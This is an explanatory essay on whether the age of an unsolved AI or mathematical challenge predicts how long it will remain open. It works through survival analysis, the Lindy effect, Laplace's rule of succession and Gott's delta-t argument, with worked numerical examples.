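# Does the age of an unsolved AI challenge predict how much longer it will last?

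## What would it mean for a challenge's age to predict its remaining lifetime?

An open challenge in artificial intelligence is a task or problem that no machine has yet solved by its stated criterion. Such challenges have lasted anywhere from less than a year to decades. Anyone trying to forecast when one will be solved usually knows its age, meaning the years since it was announced, but often knows little else that bears on the date, so it matters whether age helps predict the remaining time. Mathematical conjectures are included because they have the longest record of when problems were posed and solved, and because AI systems solved many of them in 2026.

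If a problem has gone unsolved for fifty years, people could draw three different conclusions about how much longer it will last. One is that the problem is very hard, so it will probably last a good while longer. Another is that fifty years of work must have brought the answer closer, so the problem should be solved soon. The third is that its age doesn't help predict when it will be solved, because the solution will come when somebody has the right idea, which is as likely this year as in any other.

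They could have had this argument in June 2026 about the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra about when one polynomial map can undo another. It had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model resolved it on a Sunday afternoon in July and that the verification was complete by the next morning in London. This doesn't prove the person who said "due" right, because nobody in the argument denied that an 87-year-old problem could be resolved on any given day. They disagree about how often to expect that, and settling the question requires probabilities and many cases.

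### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study how long patients live or machine parts last, has two functions that can describe how long a challenge stays unsolved. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a challenge is still unsolved t years after its declaration. The hazard rate, λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that a solution arrives at age t, given that none has arrived before. Each function determines the other (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003, *Survival Analysis Part I*).

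The link is worth working through once. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year. Of 100 such challenges about 95 get through the first year, about 95% of those get through the second, and so on. Cutting the years into ever shorter intervals turns this chain of multiplications into an exponential:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The integral is the area under the hazard curve between the declaration and age t. A hazard of 5% a year for ten years gives an area of 0.5, so S(10) = exp(−0.5), or about 61%. A hazard of 10% a year for five years, followed by five years with no chance of a solution, gives the same 61%, because S(t) depends only on the area.

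The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of challenges to be solved. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, it is about 14 years for both newly declared challenges and old ones that are still unsolved. If the hazard changes with age, the half-life depends on how old the challenges already are.

A challenge's remaining lifetime is the time from now until it is solved. A challenge of age a will still be unsolved m years from now with probability S(a + m)/S(a), where S is the survival curve, and the median remaining lifetime is the m at which this ratio reaches one half. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Ord (2023) reads this median off a graph by starting on the survival curve at the present age, following the curve until its height has halved, and measuring the horizontal distance. Age predicts remaining lifetime if and only if that distance depends on the starting age.

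The view that age is a sign of difficulty implies a hazard rate that falls with age. No single problem has to become harder for this to happen, because the rate describes the group of challenges still unsolved at each age. The view that an old challenge is "due" implies a rising hazard rate. A reasonable argument for this view is that partial results and tools accumulate until somebody can solve the problem. A bad one is the gambler's belief that a run of tails makes heads more likely. The view that age is useless for prediction implies a constant hazard rate.

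The Weibull family of curves covers all of these cases. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) discusses it in connection with how AI agents fail on long tasks. Its survival function is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard falls when κ is below 1, stays constant when κ equals 1, and rises when κ is above 1. The table shows one example of each, with s chosen so that half of all new challenges are solved within twenty years.

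| Hazard rate | κ | Median remaining lifetime at age 0 | At age 10 | At age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ("it must be very hard") | 1/2 | 20 years | 48 years | 77 years |
| Constant ("age tells us nothing") | 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Rising ("it is due") | 2 | 20 years | 12 years | 5 years |

People who agree about new challenges can thus differ by a factor of fifteen about how much longer a forty-year-old one will last. They also differ about how many challenges should still be open at that age. The falling hazard implies 38 in 100, the constant hazard 25, and the rising hazard 6. It is therefore a little surprising to find so many old problems still open if the hazard rises with age.

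The pattern in the top row, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have longer left, is called the Lindy effect. Clark and colleagues illustrate a constant hazard with healthy people, a rising one with leukaemia patients and a falling one with patients recovering from surgery. They also describe a hazard that rises and then falls, as in tuberculosis. A challenge might well follow this last pattern if it attracts many people some years after its declaration and they later lose interest.

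### Challenges that have not finished lasting

To find out which row is closest to the truth, we could collect past challenges and measure how long each one lasted. Some are still unsolved, so we know only the minimum time they will last. For example, a challenge that dates from 1981 and is still open in 2026 has a lifetime of more than 45 years. Statisticians call this right-censoring.

Averaging the lifetimes of only the solved challenges underestimates how long challenges last, sometimes by a wide margin, because the longer a challenge lasts, the more likely it is to be left out. If a hundred challenges are all ten years old, those already solved took at most ten years each. Their average therefore can't exceed ten years, even if the typical challenge in the group will take a century.

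Counting how many challenges remain unsolved can also mislead us about how long they last, if most of them are new. Stalpers and Kaplan (2018), in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, revisit fifty breast cancer patients whom the surgeon William Halsted reported on in 1894. Nineteen had died, a crude survival rate of 62%, but Halsted had operated on many of the others only recently. Adjusting for this lowers the share who survived more than three years to 41%.

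The standard remedy dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* showed how to count each case for as long as it was observed. Kaplan had been working on vacuum tubes and Meier on cancer, but their method applies to any event that ends a lifetime. In one of their examples, 100 items go on test one year and 1,000 more the next. Of the first batch, 70 fail in their first year, 15 fail in their second, and 15 survive both. Of the second batch, 750 fail in their first year and 250 are still working when the study stops. Excluding those 250 would suggest that only 15 of 850 items, or 1.8%, last two years. Kaplan and Meier instead estimate survival for each year separately. Across both batches, 280 of 1,100 items, or 25.5%, survived their first year. Of the 30 items followed into a second year, half survived it. Multiplying the two rates gives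 a two-year survival estimate of 12.7%, about seven times the other figure.

The same multiplication works for challenges, with a new step each time one is solved. Here are five invented examples as of 2026. A (declared in 1990) was solved after 3 years, B (2001) after 8 and D (1985) after 20. C (2014) and E (1981) are still open, at ages 12 and 45.

| Age in years | What happens | Challenges under observation just before | Share that stay unsolved | S(t) |
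|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A falls | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 8 | B falls | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 12 | C leaves the count, still open | 3 | no step | 0.60 |
| 20 | D falls | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 45 | E leaves the count, still open | 1 | no step | 0.30 |

Each time a challenge is solved, S(t), the estimated share still unsolved at age t, is multiplied by the fraction of challenges under observation just before that stay unsolved. Open challenges don't lower S(t) when they leave the count, but they make later drops larger because fewer challenges remain under observation. The estimated median lifetime is 20 years, the first age at which S(t) is at or below one half. The three solved challenges lasted about 10 years on average.

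Leaving out both open challenges would put the share still unsolved after 20 years at zero. Assuming that C lasts that long would put it at two in five, or 0.40. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.30 because it assumes that C has the same prospects from age 12 onwards as the two challenges observed past that age. One of those was solved by age 20 and the other was not, so C counts as half a survivor.

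The curve also gives remaining lifetimes. For a challenge of age 12, like C, S(t) falls from 0.60 to half of that at age 20, so the median remaining lifetime is 8 years. The curve gives no median remaining lifetime for E, because Kaplan and Meier leave it undefined beyond the longest observation if that case is still open, saying only that it lies between zero and its last value. This is awkward because the curve stops at the oldest open challenges, which are the ones people argue about most.

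Five cases are far too few. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.24 for the estimate of 0.30 at age 20. More cases would not solve another possible problem. The method is valid only if challenges that leave the count at a given age have the same prospects as those that stay. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who withdraw from a trial because the drug is making them ill. A contest that its organisers end because no entrant has come close would be similar. Kaplan and Meier point to changes over time, such as a new surgical technique that helps only recent patients. In the invented data, the forecast for C after 2026 rests on what happened to D between 1997 and 2005. If machines have become much better at such problems since then, D's history is a poor basis for the forecast, however carefully one handles the open cases.

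### What to fix before counting

All of this assumes that every challenge has a first date, a last date and a status on that last date. Researchers can mostly look these up in a patient's file, but for challenges they have to decide them, preferably before seeing how each choice affects the survival curve.

A challenge's age depends on the starting date. The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old when it was resolved, counting from 1939, when no machine could have attempted it. It lasted about a year counting from mid-2025, when, according to Fortune, AI systems began to make headway on unsolved mathematics. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The starting date can also be unclear because a problem was worded ambiguously. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the mathematician Paul Erdős stated some of his problems this way, and that Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public list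 of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each. If that version dates from the list, it is not obvious that the problem's age should be counted from when Erdős posed it.

The last date depends on what counts as solving. On Bloom's list, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. Treating the date of the change as the date of solution would overstate how long those problems lasted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids part of this difficulty in its collection of open problems by choosing ones for which a computer program can check any proposed answer.

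A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which developers compare their models, and whether it has ended is a matter of degree. People often treat it as finished at saturation, when it no longer separates the best models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses an index of saturation that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the statistical error in those scores. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks, and it is divided into five bands from "very low" to "very high", the last beginning at 0.9. One could date a benchmark's end from its entry into any of the upper bands, but the scores themselves matter too. If the five best models all score between 1% and 2% on a test of 100 questions, the gap is tiny even though the test is far from solved.

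A challenge's lifetime also depends on whether human help is allowed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts open problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance". The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was proved on 20 November 2026 by the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models. That is a lifetime of 167 years if help is allowed, but if the challenge was for a machine to prove it alone, the case is right-censored at 167 years, because no machine can now be the first to prove it. Clark and colleagues treat patients who die of other causes the same way when a study concerns deaths from one cancer only. But the problems that people solve first, with or without machines, are probably also easier for machines, so under the stricter rule the censored cases would no longer resemble those that remain.

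The evidence on lifetimes comes from conjectures, benchmarks and publicly declared contests. Conjectures have the longest history and end clearly, with a proof or a counterexample. At least one analysis of them, Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, finds a nearly constant hazard. Benchmarks have exact release dates but unclear end dates. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studies how they saturate. Publicly declared contests come closest to having both dates in writing, provided the organisers said what would count as winning. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, AI models solved five of the six problems, which was enough for a gold medal. A challenge to win gold therefore ended that summer, while a challenge to get full marks stayed open.

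## When does lasting longer mean having longer to go?

The Lindy effect is named after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show-business news. The writer Albert Goldman described their folklore in "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in *The New Republic*. Their theory was nearly the opposite of what the name now means. They thought a performer had a limited stock of material, so appearing on television every week would use it up and soon end a career, while someone who made only occasional guest appearances could keep working into old age.

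The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned the idea round in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). However much work a person has produced so far, he wrote, "it will on the average continue for an equal additional amount". Nassim Taleb then extended this in *Antifragile* (2012) to anything without a natural limit to its lifespan, such as a book or a technology. A book that has been in print for forty years can expect forty more, and if it lasts another decade it can expect fifty more. (Taleb also writes that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, but on his own figures it adds one year.)

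Whether an open challenge shows the Lindy effect depends on how its hazard rate, or a forecaster's estimate of it, changes with age. By Taleb's rule, an open challenge should show the effect because a mathematical question doesn't wear out. But Ord points out that many insects and frogs wear out yet have a falling hazard rate over much of their lives, so perishability doesn't determine whether the effect occurs.

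### Means, medians and the Pareto law

In its broad form, the Lindy effect means only that remaining lifetime tends to grow with age. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy's Law*, calls this "anti-aging". In narrower versions, the average remaining lifetime, or in some cases the median, is proportional to age.

Proportionality is a strong assumption, because it fixes the whole shape of the survival curve. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) adapts Eliazar's proof of this to signals from extraterrestrial technology, but the argument works for any lifetime. The mean remaining lifetime at age t is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). If it always equals p times the age, then

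∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = p · t · S(t)

Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = p · S(t) + p · t · S′(t). Rearranging this shows that the hazard rate, −S′(t)/S(t), equals (1 + 1/p)/t, so it halves every time the age doubles. The only survival function with such a hazard is the Pareto function, a power law:

S(t) = (t₀/t)^α for t ≥ t₀

Here t₀ is the youngest age at which the law applies, and α = 1 + 1/p. If the mean remaining lifetime equals the age, as Mandelbrot and Taleb say, then p = 1 and α = 2.

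The median version also gives a Pareto function, but with a different exponent. If the median remaining lifetime is always q times the age, the survival function must halve between age t and age (1 + q)t. That requires (1 + q)^α = 2, or α = ln 2/ln(1 + q). When the median remaining lifetime equals the age, q and α are both 1.

The two exponents give quite different forecasts for a challenge that is forty years old.

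| | Mean equals age (α = 2) | Median equals age (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate now | 5% a year | 2.5% a year |
| Median remaining lifetime | 17 years | 40 years |
| Mean remaining lifetime | 40 years | infinite |
| Chance of staying open another 100 years | 8% | 29% |

The mean and median remaining lifetimes cannot both equal a challenge's current age, because a few very long lifetimes pull the mean of a Pareto distribution well above its median. Anyone who says that a challenge will probably last "as long again" should therefore say which they mean. Ord's analysis favours the median. With α at 1 or below, the mean depends entirely on lifetimes far longer than any on record, and some new development could prevent challenges from lasting that long. For example, a new kind of solver might solve most of the very old challenges within a few years.

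*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the "as long again" rule on the wheeled changing huts that bathers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. It counts a forecast as correct if the predicted total lifespan is within 25% of the actual 185 years. Someone who predicted every year that the huts would last as long again would have been correct only between 1805 and 1851, about a quarter of the time. The piece concludes that the Lindy effect is usually wrong.

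The rule would score one quarter on anything, not just bathing machines, because twice a thing's age is within 25% of its total lifespan only when the thing is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through. A median forecast should be too low half the time and too high half the time, often by a lot. With α at 1, the middle half of the possible outcomes for a forty-year-old challenge runs from 13 more years to 120. It's fair to complain that age is such a weak guide, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

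The Pareto law has a worse problem with young challenges. Its hazard rate is α divided by the age, which grows without limit as the age approaches zero. If α is 1, a challenge announced yesterday has an even chance of being solved by tomorrow. A usable version needs some estimate of how hard challenges are before anyone has tried them.

### Learning how hard a challenge is

The Pareto law describes a falling hazard rate but doesn't explain it. For challenges, the main reason is probably that they differ in difficulty and forecasters can't tell in advance which are harder.

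In an invented set of 1,000 challenges, half are easy, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, and half are hard, with a hazard rate of 2%. These rates stay constant. The average hazard rate among unsolved challenges starts at 11%. After ten years, about 68 easy challenges and 409 hard ones are still unsolved, and the average is 4.6%. After forty years, practically all the easy ones have been solved and the average is 2%.

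The same arithmetic works for a forecaster with a single challenge and no group to compare it with. If they start out thinking it equally likely to be easy or hard, ten years without a solution should make them 86% sure that it is hard. In Ord's terms, each possible hazard rate gives its own survival curve, and the forecaster's curve is the average of them. The longer the challenge goes unsolved, the more weight the lower rates get, so the estimated hazard falls even though each possible rate is constant.

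Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a version of this two centuries ago for the case of complete ignorance. Suppose that each year brings a solution with the same unknown probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand. The chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of p gets a weight in that proportion. The new average of p is

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

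Under Laplace's rule of succession, a challenge that has gone unsolved for forty years has a 1 in 42 chance of being solved next year. After n failed years, the chance that the next m years also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which equals one half when m is n + 1. A forty-year-old challenge therefore has an even chance of lasting another 41 years, which is almost exactly the median version of the Lindy effect.

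In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counts 64 years without AGI from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field is usually said to have begun, to the start of 2020. The rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of being developed in 2020 and a 20% chance over the sixteen years to 2036.

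Davidson doesn't accept these numbers, because in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to that first 50%. The answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises Davidson's ten-year figure from 91% to 99%.

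*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the rule's dependence on the choice of time unit. Its example is a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next ten years if each trial lasts a decade, and 52% if each lasts a year. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%. In general, after T years without the event, the paper's formula gives a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that it won't happen for another t years. This is the Pareto law with α = 1, which Gott's delta-t argument also reaches through different reasoning. The formula is still far too optimistic about new and difficult challenges, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when success should take a long time and the record is short.

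### Putting in what is known about difficulty

A gamma distribution over the hazard rate is a convenient way to put some prior knowledge back in. It has two settings, a and b, and its average is a/b. They work roughly like a record of earlier experience, as if the forecaster had already seen a solutions in b years of trying. Averaging the exponential survival curves over this distribution gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · [b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ = (b/(b + t))^a

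where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The integral is simple because t years of failure have the same effect as adding t to b. The estimated hazard rate at age t is therefore a/(b + t). For a new challenge this is a/b, a finite number, and at great ages the curve behaves like a Pareto law with exponent a.

With a = 1 and b = 10, the estimate starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% at age 10 and 2% at age 40. The median remaining lifetime is b + t, so it rises from 10 years to 20 and then to 50. Davidson's rule has the same form. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Here v is his number of "virtual successes" and corresponds to a.

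A challenge's age is informative when it is long compared with the time people could reasonably have expected the challenge to take. Davidson's central estimate for AGI starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, and 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364, or from 0.33% to 0.27%. A forecaster who had started at 1/10 would have dropped to 1/74 over the same period. Someone who expected a long wait has therefore learned very little from the wait so far, and Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence against its arrival by 2036.

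The other setting, a, also matters, and it is harder to choose sensibly. It controls how much of the probability lies on hazard rates close to zero, that is, on extremely hard challenges. If the starting hazard is still 10% a year and a = 2, a forty-year-old challenge has a hazard rate of 3.3% and a median remaining lifetime of 25 years. With a = 1/2, the bottom of the range Davidson finds reasonable for AGI, the same challenge has a hazard rate of 1.1% and a median of 135 years. Two forecasters who agreed about the average difficulty of new challenges could therefore differ by more than a factor of five in their median estimates for old ones.

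The broad pattern doesn't depend on a gamma distribution. Ord gives the hazard rate a uniform distribution between zero and some maximum, and his survival curve also approaches a Pareto law with α = 1 at great ages.

### Challenges that may be impossible

In all of these models, every challenge is eventually solved, since S(t) goes to zero as t grows. This is too optimistic because some challenges may be impossible, such as proving a statement that turns out to be false.

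Philosophers met the same difficulty when reasoning about general laws. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) illustrates it with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Under Laplace's rule, an exception in the next case is very unlikely, but one is certain to turn up eventually, because the rule assigns zero probability to the conjecture always holding. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed reserving some probability for that possibility.

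For a challenge, the corresponding law is that every attempt will fail. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 10% chance at the outset and otherwise expects a constant hazard rate of 5% a year. A challenge that can be solved has a chance of e⁻², or 13.5%, of lasting forty years anyway, while an impossible one is sure to last. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a forty-year-old challenge is impossible:

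0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.135) ≈ 45%

The estimated hazard rate has meanwhile dropped from 4.5% a year to 2.7%, and the median remaining lifetime has risen from 16 years to 48. At about age 44, the chance that the challenge is impossible passes one half. From then on there is no median remaining lifetime, because the challenge is more likely never to be solved than to be solved. This is a rather extreme Lindy effect, and it arises in a group where every solvable challenge has the same known hazard.

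The 45% depends heavily on the assumed 5%. By default, Haldane gives the exceptionless law a 50% chance and otherwise uses Laplace's uniform spread. Applied to challenges, this would make a forty-year-old one 98% likely to be impossible, mostly because Laplace's rule makes early success so likely. Davidson runs a similar calculation for AGI, starting with a 20% chance that it is impossible. By 2020 that chance has risen to 23% if the first-year chance of success was 1/300, to 29% if it was 1/100 and to 67% if it was 1/10. He finds the large updates implausible and takes them as a reason to prefer the lower first-year chances.

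The answer also depends heavily on which years count as failures. Years in which nobody made a serious attempt are no evidence that a challenge is impossible, or even hard. When Davidson counts from 2000 instead of 1956, because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around then, most of the update from past failure disappears. Likewise, most of the Jacobian conjecture's 87 years are no evidence that it was hard for machines.

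### Harder, or hard all along?

In the mixtures above, the forecaster learns that a challenge was hard all along, but the challenge doesn't become harder. Ord calls this change evidential rather than causal. Taleb gives a causal explanation of the Lindy effect, in which some things gain strength from the shocks they survive.

Going unsolved might also lower a challenge's own hazard rate. People try the obvious approaches first, and when these fail, some researchers may move on to other work. The survival curve might look the same as in a mixture, and so might the forecast for a challenge if nobody intervenes, but the effect of an intervention would differ. If the hazard rate fell because people gave up, a large prize could bring them back and restore it, but if the challenge was always this hard, a prize that only restored the old level of effort would restore the old, low chance of success.

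Ord suggests distinguishing the two cases by inspecting individual objects closely or by repeating experiments on one of them. Such experiments can't be repeated on an AI challenge, because it can be solved for the first time only once. Records of how many people were still working on old challenges, and with what resources, would help, but they are rare.

In 2021 Taleb proposed another mechanism, which combines elements of both. Each thing has a robustness that drifts up and down at random, and it ends when its robustness falls below some limit. This gives a Pareto law with exponent 1/2, so the median remaining lifetime is three times the age. For a challenge, the drifting quantity would have to be the distance to a solution. It is hard to believe that this distance is as likely to grow as to shrink, because partial results stay proved. If it tends to shrink at a steady rate, however slow,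 the hazard rate at great ages levels off above zero and the Lindy effect fades.

Ord also distinguishes between empirical and epistemic Lindy effects. An empirical effect appears in observed lifetimes, so data can confirm or refute it. An epistemic effect appears in a rational forecaster's estimates, so we can judge it only by whether the starting assumptions were good. Someone who knew the true distribution of lifetimes for certain would see either both effects or neither. Someone with no data and a single unfamiliar challenge may be right to expect more remaining time the longer it has gone unsolved, even if a later study of similar challenges finds no such pattern.

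*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds that in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, older links are less likely to be superseded by newer ones. In every experiment, a log-normal distribution fitted the time until a link was superseded better than the Weibull curves did. Under a log-normal distribution, the rate at which surviving links are superseded first rises with age and then falls, but it was falling over most of the range observed. The paper attributes the log-normal fit to mixing links with different typical lifetimes. That is a natural explanation, but the good fit alone can't establish it, because links that really did become more secure with age could produce a similar curve.

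In the mixture model, each challenge has its own constant hazard rate. If these rates differ a good deal, the hazard rate of the whole group must fall with age. Bergal found a nearly constant hazard rate for mathematical conjectures, which counts slightly against the Lindy effect. Either the conjectures' individual hazard rates differed less than one would expect, or something else raised those rates as the easier conjectures were solved.

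### When the effect fails

If a forecaster knows the hazard rate and it is constant, a challenge's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. In Ord's example of radioactive atoms, those that have lasted longest tend to have longest to go when the atoms are of many different isotopes, but not when they are all of one isotope. A forecaster who could place a challenge in a narrow class of equally difficult ones would likewise learn nothing more from its age. The more precisely a forecaster knows the hazard rate, the less age improves the prediction. Human mortality is so well known from data on millions of lifespans that one more person's survival barely changes the estimates.

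The effect also fades if the hazard rate has a minimum above zero. In the group of 1,000 easy and hard challenges, that minimum is 2% a year, so once the easy ones have been solved, further survival doesn't change how much longer a challenge is expected to last. The table compares the median remaining lifetime for that group, for a known hazard, and for the gamma mixture, which has no such minimum.

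| Age | Known hazard of 10% a year | Half at 20% a year, half at 2% | Gamma mixture (a = 1, b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 7 years | 27 years | 20 years |
| 40 | 7 years | 35 years | 50 years |
| 80 | 7 years | 35 years | 90 years |

At age 10, the group with a floor shows the stronger effect. The expected difference appears only at greater ages, where there are few cases, so it is hard to tell from data on challenges that lasted ten or twenty years whether a floor exists.

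If every open challenge has at least a 1% chance of being solved each year, the median remaining lifetime can't exceed 69 years, however old the challenge is. Such a minimum might be plausible if each new generation of AI models is tried on every problem on some public list. But a forecaster who accepts it has to give up the 10% chance of impossibility, because an impossible challenge has a hazard rate of zero. A hazard rate that rises fast enough over time can also cancel the effect.

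## Does Gott's delta-t argument work for open challenges?

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who later became an astrophysicist at Princeton, visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. It was eight years old, and he knew little else that would help. As he explains in *A grim reckoning* (1997), his visit was not timed to the Wall's construction or fall, so he was probably seeing it at a random moment in its life. There was then a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of that life. At the start of the middle half, the future is three times as long as the past, and at the end it is a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

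He eventually published the idea in *Nature* as the "delta-t argument" (Gott, 1993, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's place, or here the moment of observation, isn't special. The argument is attractive for open challenges because it seems to require only an age, whereas Laplace's rule and the gamma mixtures also required an assumption about how hard challenges are.

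### From a random moment to a forecast

Let r be the fraction of a challenge's lifetime that has already passed. If now is a random moment in that lifetime, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A challenge of age a has a total lifetime of a/r, so its remaining lifetime is

a/r − a = a(1 − r)/r

There is a 95% chance that r lies between 1/40 and 39/40. At the lower end the remaining lifetime is 39 times the age, and at the upper end it is 1/39 of the age. With 95% probability, therefore,

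a/39 < remaining lifetime < 39a

The remaining lifetime is more than Y times the age whenever r is below 1/(1 + Y), which has probability 1/(1 + Y). This is again the Pareto law with α = 1. Setting Y to 1 gives a probability of one half, so the median remaining lifetime equals the age.

Gott tested the 95% version on the day his paper appeared, 27 May 1993. He found 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway and telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been open. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had run for 24 days and lasted another 765, within the limit of 936. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 of the 44 had closed, all within their intervals. Gott's *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) adds the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the same day. The forecast was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55%. (He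 assumed that nobody still in office would stay past the age of 100.)

That is almost exactly what the rule predicted. But the intervals are very wide, with an upper limit 1,521 times the lower one. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, so the rule predicted that it would close between 100 days and 415 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves objected that anyone could have had the same success by choosing a similarly wide interval without any analysis (Caves, 2000, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*). He thought it more revealing to look at the high probabilities the rule gives to very long runs.

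### The prior behind the rule

Gott also accepted a Bayesian version of the argument, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Before learning the age, the forecaster gives each possible total lifetime T a weight proportional to 1/T. This is the Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, and it treats all orders of magnitude alike. A lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years, or 100 to 1,000. If the moment of asking is random, the chance of catching the challenge at any particular age is also proportional to 1/T, provided T is longer than that age. Multiplying the two gives 1/T², and scaling this so that the probabilities add up to one gives

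p(T | a) = a/T² for T ≥ a

The probability that T exceeds (1 + Y)a is then 1/(1 + Y), as before.

So the argument does include an assumption about difficulty. Taken literally, the assumption is strange for challenges, because it makes a lifetime of one to ten seconds as likely as a lifetime of one to ten years. It is less strange for lifetimes between a year and a few centuries, and a forecaster who knew only a challenge's age might accept it over that range.

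Caves mainly objects to the second 1/T. A challenge that lasts a hundred years is open on ten times as many dates as one that lasts ten, so a challenge found open on a random date is more likely to be a long one. Learning that it is open should therefore multiply the weight of each lifetime by T. Learning its age then divides the weight by T, and the two steps cancel. This leaves the original prior with lifetimes shorter than the present age a removed. The chance of lasting another m years is then S(a + m)/S(a), the same as without the assumption of a random date.

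On this analysis, Gott's reasoning is correct only for someone who doesn't know the problem's age. If a friend mentions an open problem without saying when it was posed, it is fair to give even odds that it is in the first half of its life. But those odds don't give a forecast in years, because there is no known age to multiply. In a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) finds that for someone who does know the age, Gott's numbers follow only from a prior of 1/T². He would use that prior only when there is no identifiable time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a typical career.

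Caves had already made the point with dogs. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it wouldn't live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance, so Gott could expect to win $3,000 and had only a 7 in 64 chance of losing money overall. Gott declined, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

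Gott replied that the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected his 95% intervals to hold for at least 22 of the 24, which was reasonable. But someone who picks a dog at random and then learns that it is 12 years old knows as much about it as Caves did about his six, and it would be odd for them to give it an even chance of living to 24. People who ask about a particular challenge are nearly always in this position.

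Another of Gott's forecasts is closer to an open challenge, because it concerned something that people had repeatedly tried and failed to do. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott gave a 95% chance that their next win would come between 1999 and 5077, and they won in 2005. Caves points out that Gott's rule gave only a 10% chance of a win by then. Giving each of thirty clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. One win is too little evidence to choose between the two estimates, but the second is based on a known fact about baseball, the number of clubs, and knowing how long the White Sox had gone without winning adds little to it.

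Caves allows that age can help predict survival. He suggests a hazard rate of (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where T is now the age reached and τ is a time scale. This gives Gott's rule when β is 0 and a constant hazard when β is 1. Values of β in between give a Weibull distribution with a falling hazard. He applies the formula to *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, using a time scale of 60 years. The chance that the journal lasts another 123 years is 50% under Gott's rule, 31% with β at one half and 13% with a constant hazard. Even a rough idea of the time scale can therefore change the forecast a lot.

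### What its defenders keep

*Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) calls Gott's reasoning self-refuting and objects that it assumes the human race won't last forever. The same objection applies to challenges, because an impossible one has no end, so we can't be some fraction of the way through its life. But in January 2005 Monton added a note to the paper's online record saying that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" when no other information is available.

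Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), explain why you should expect something that has lasted longer to continue for longer. In their example, you visit a park on another planet, knowing nothing about how long its geysers erupt. A clock shows that one has been erupting for ten minutes and another for ten years. You would hardly be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but if the second did, you would feel you had arrived at an extraordinary moment. So you should expect the second to go on for longer.

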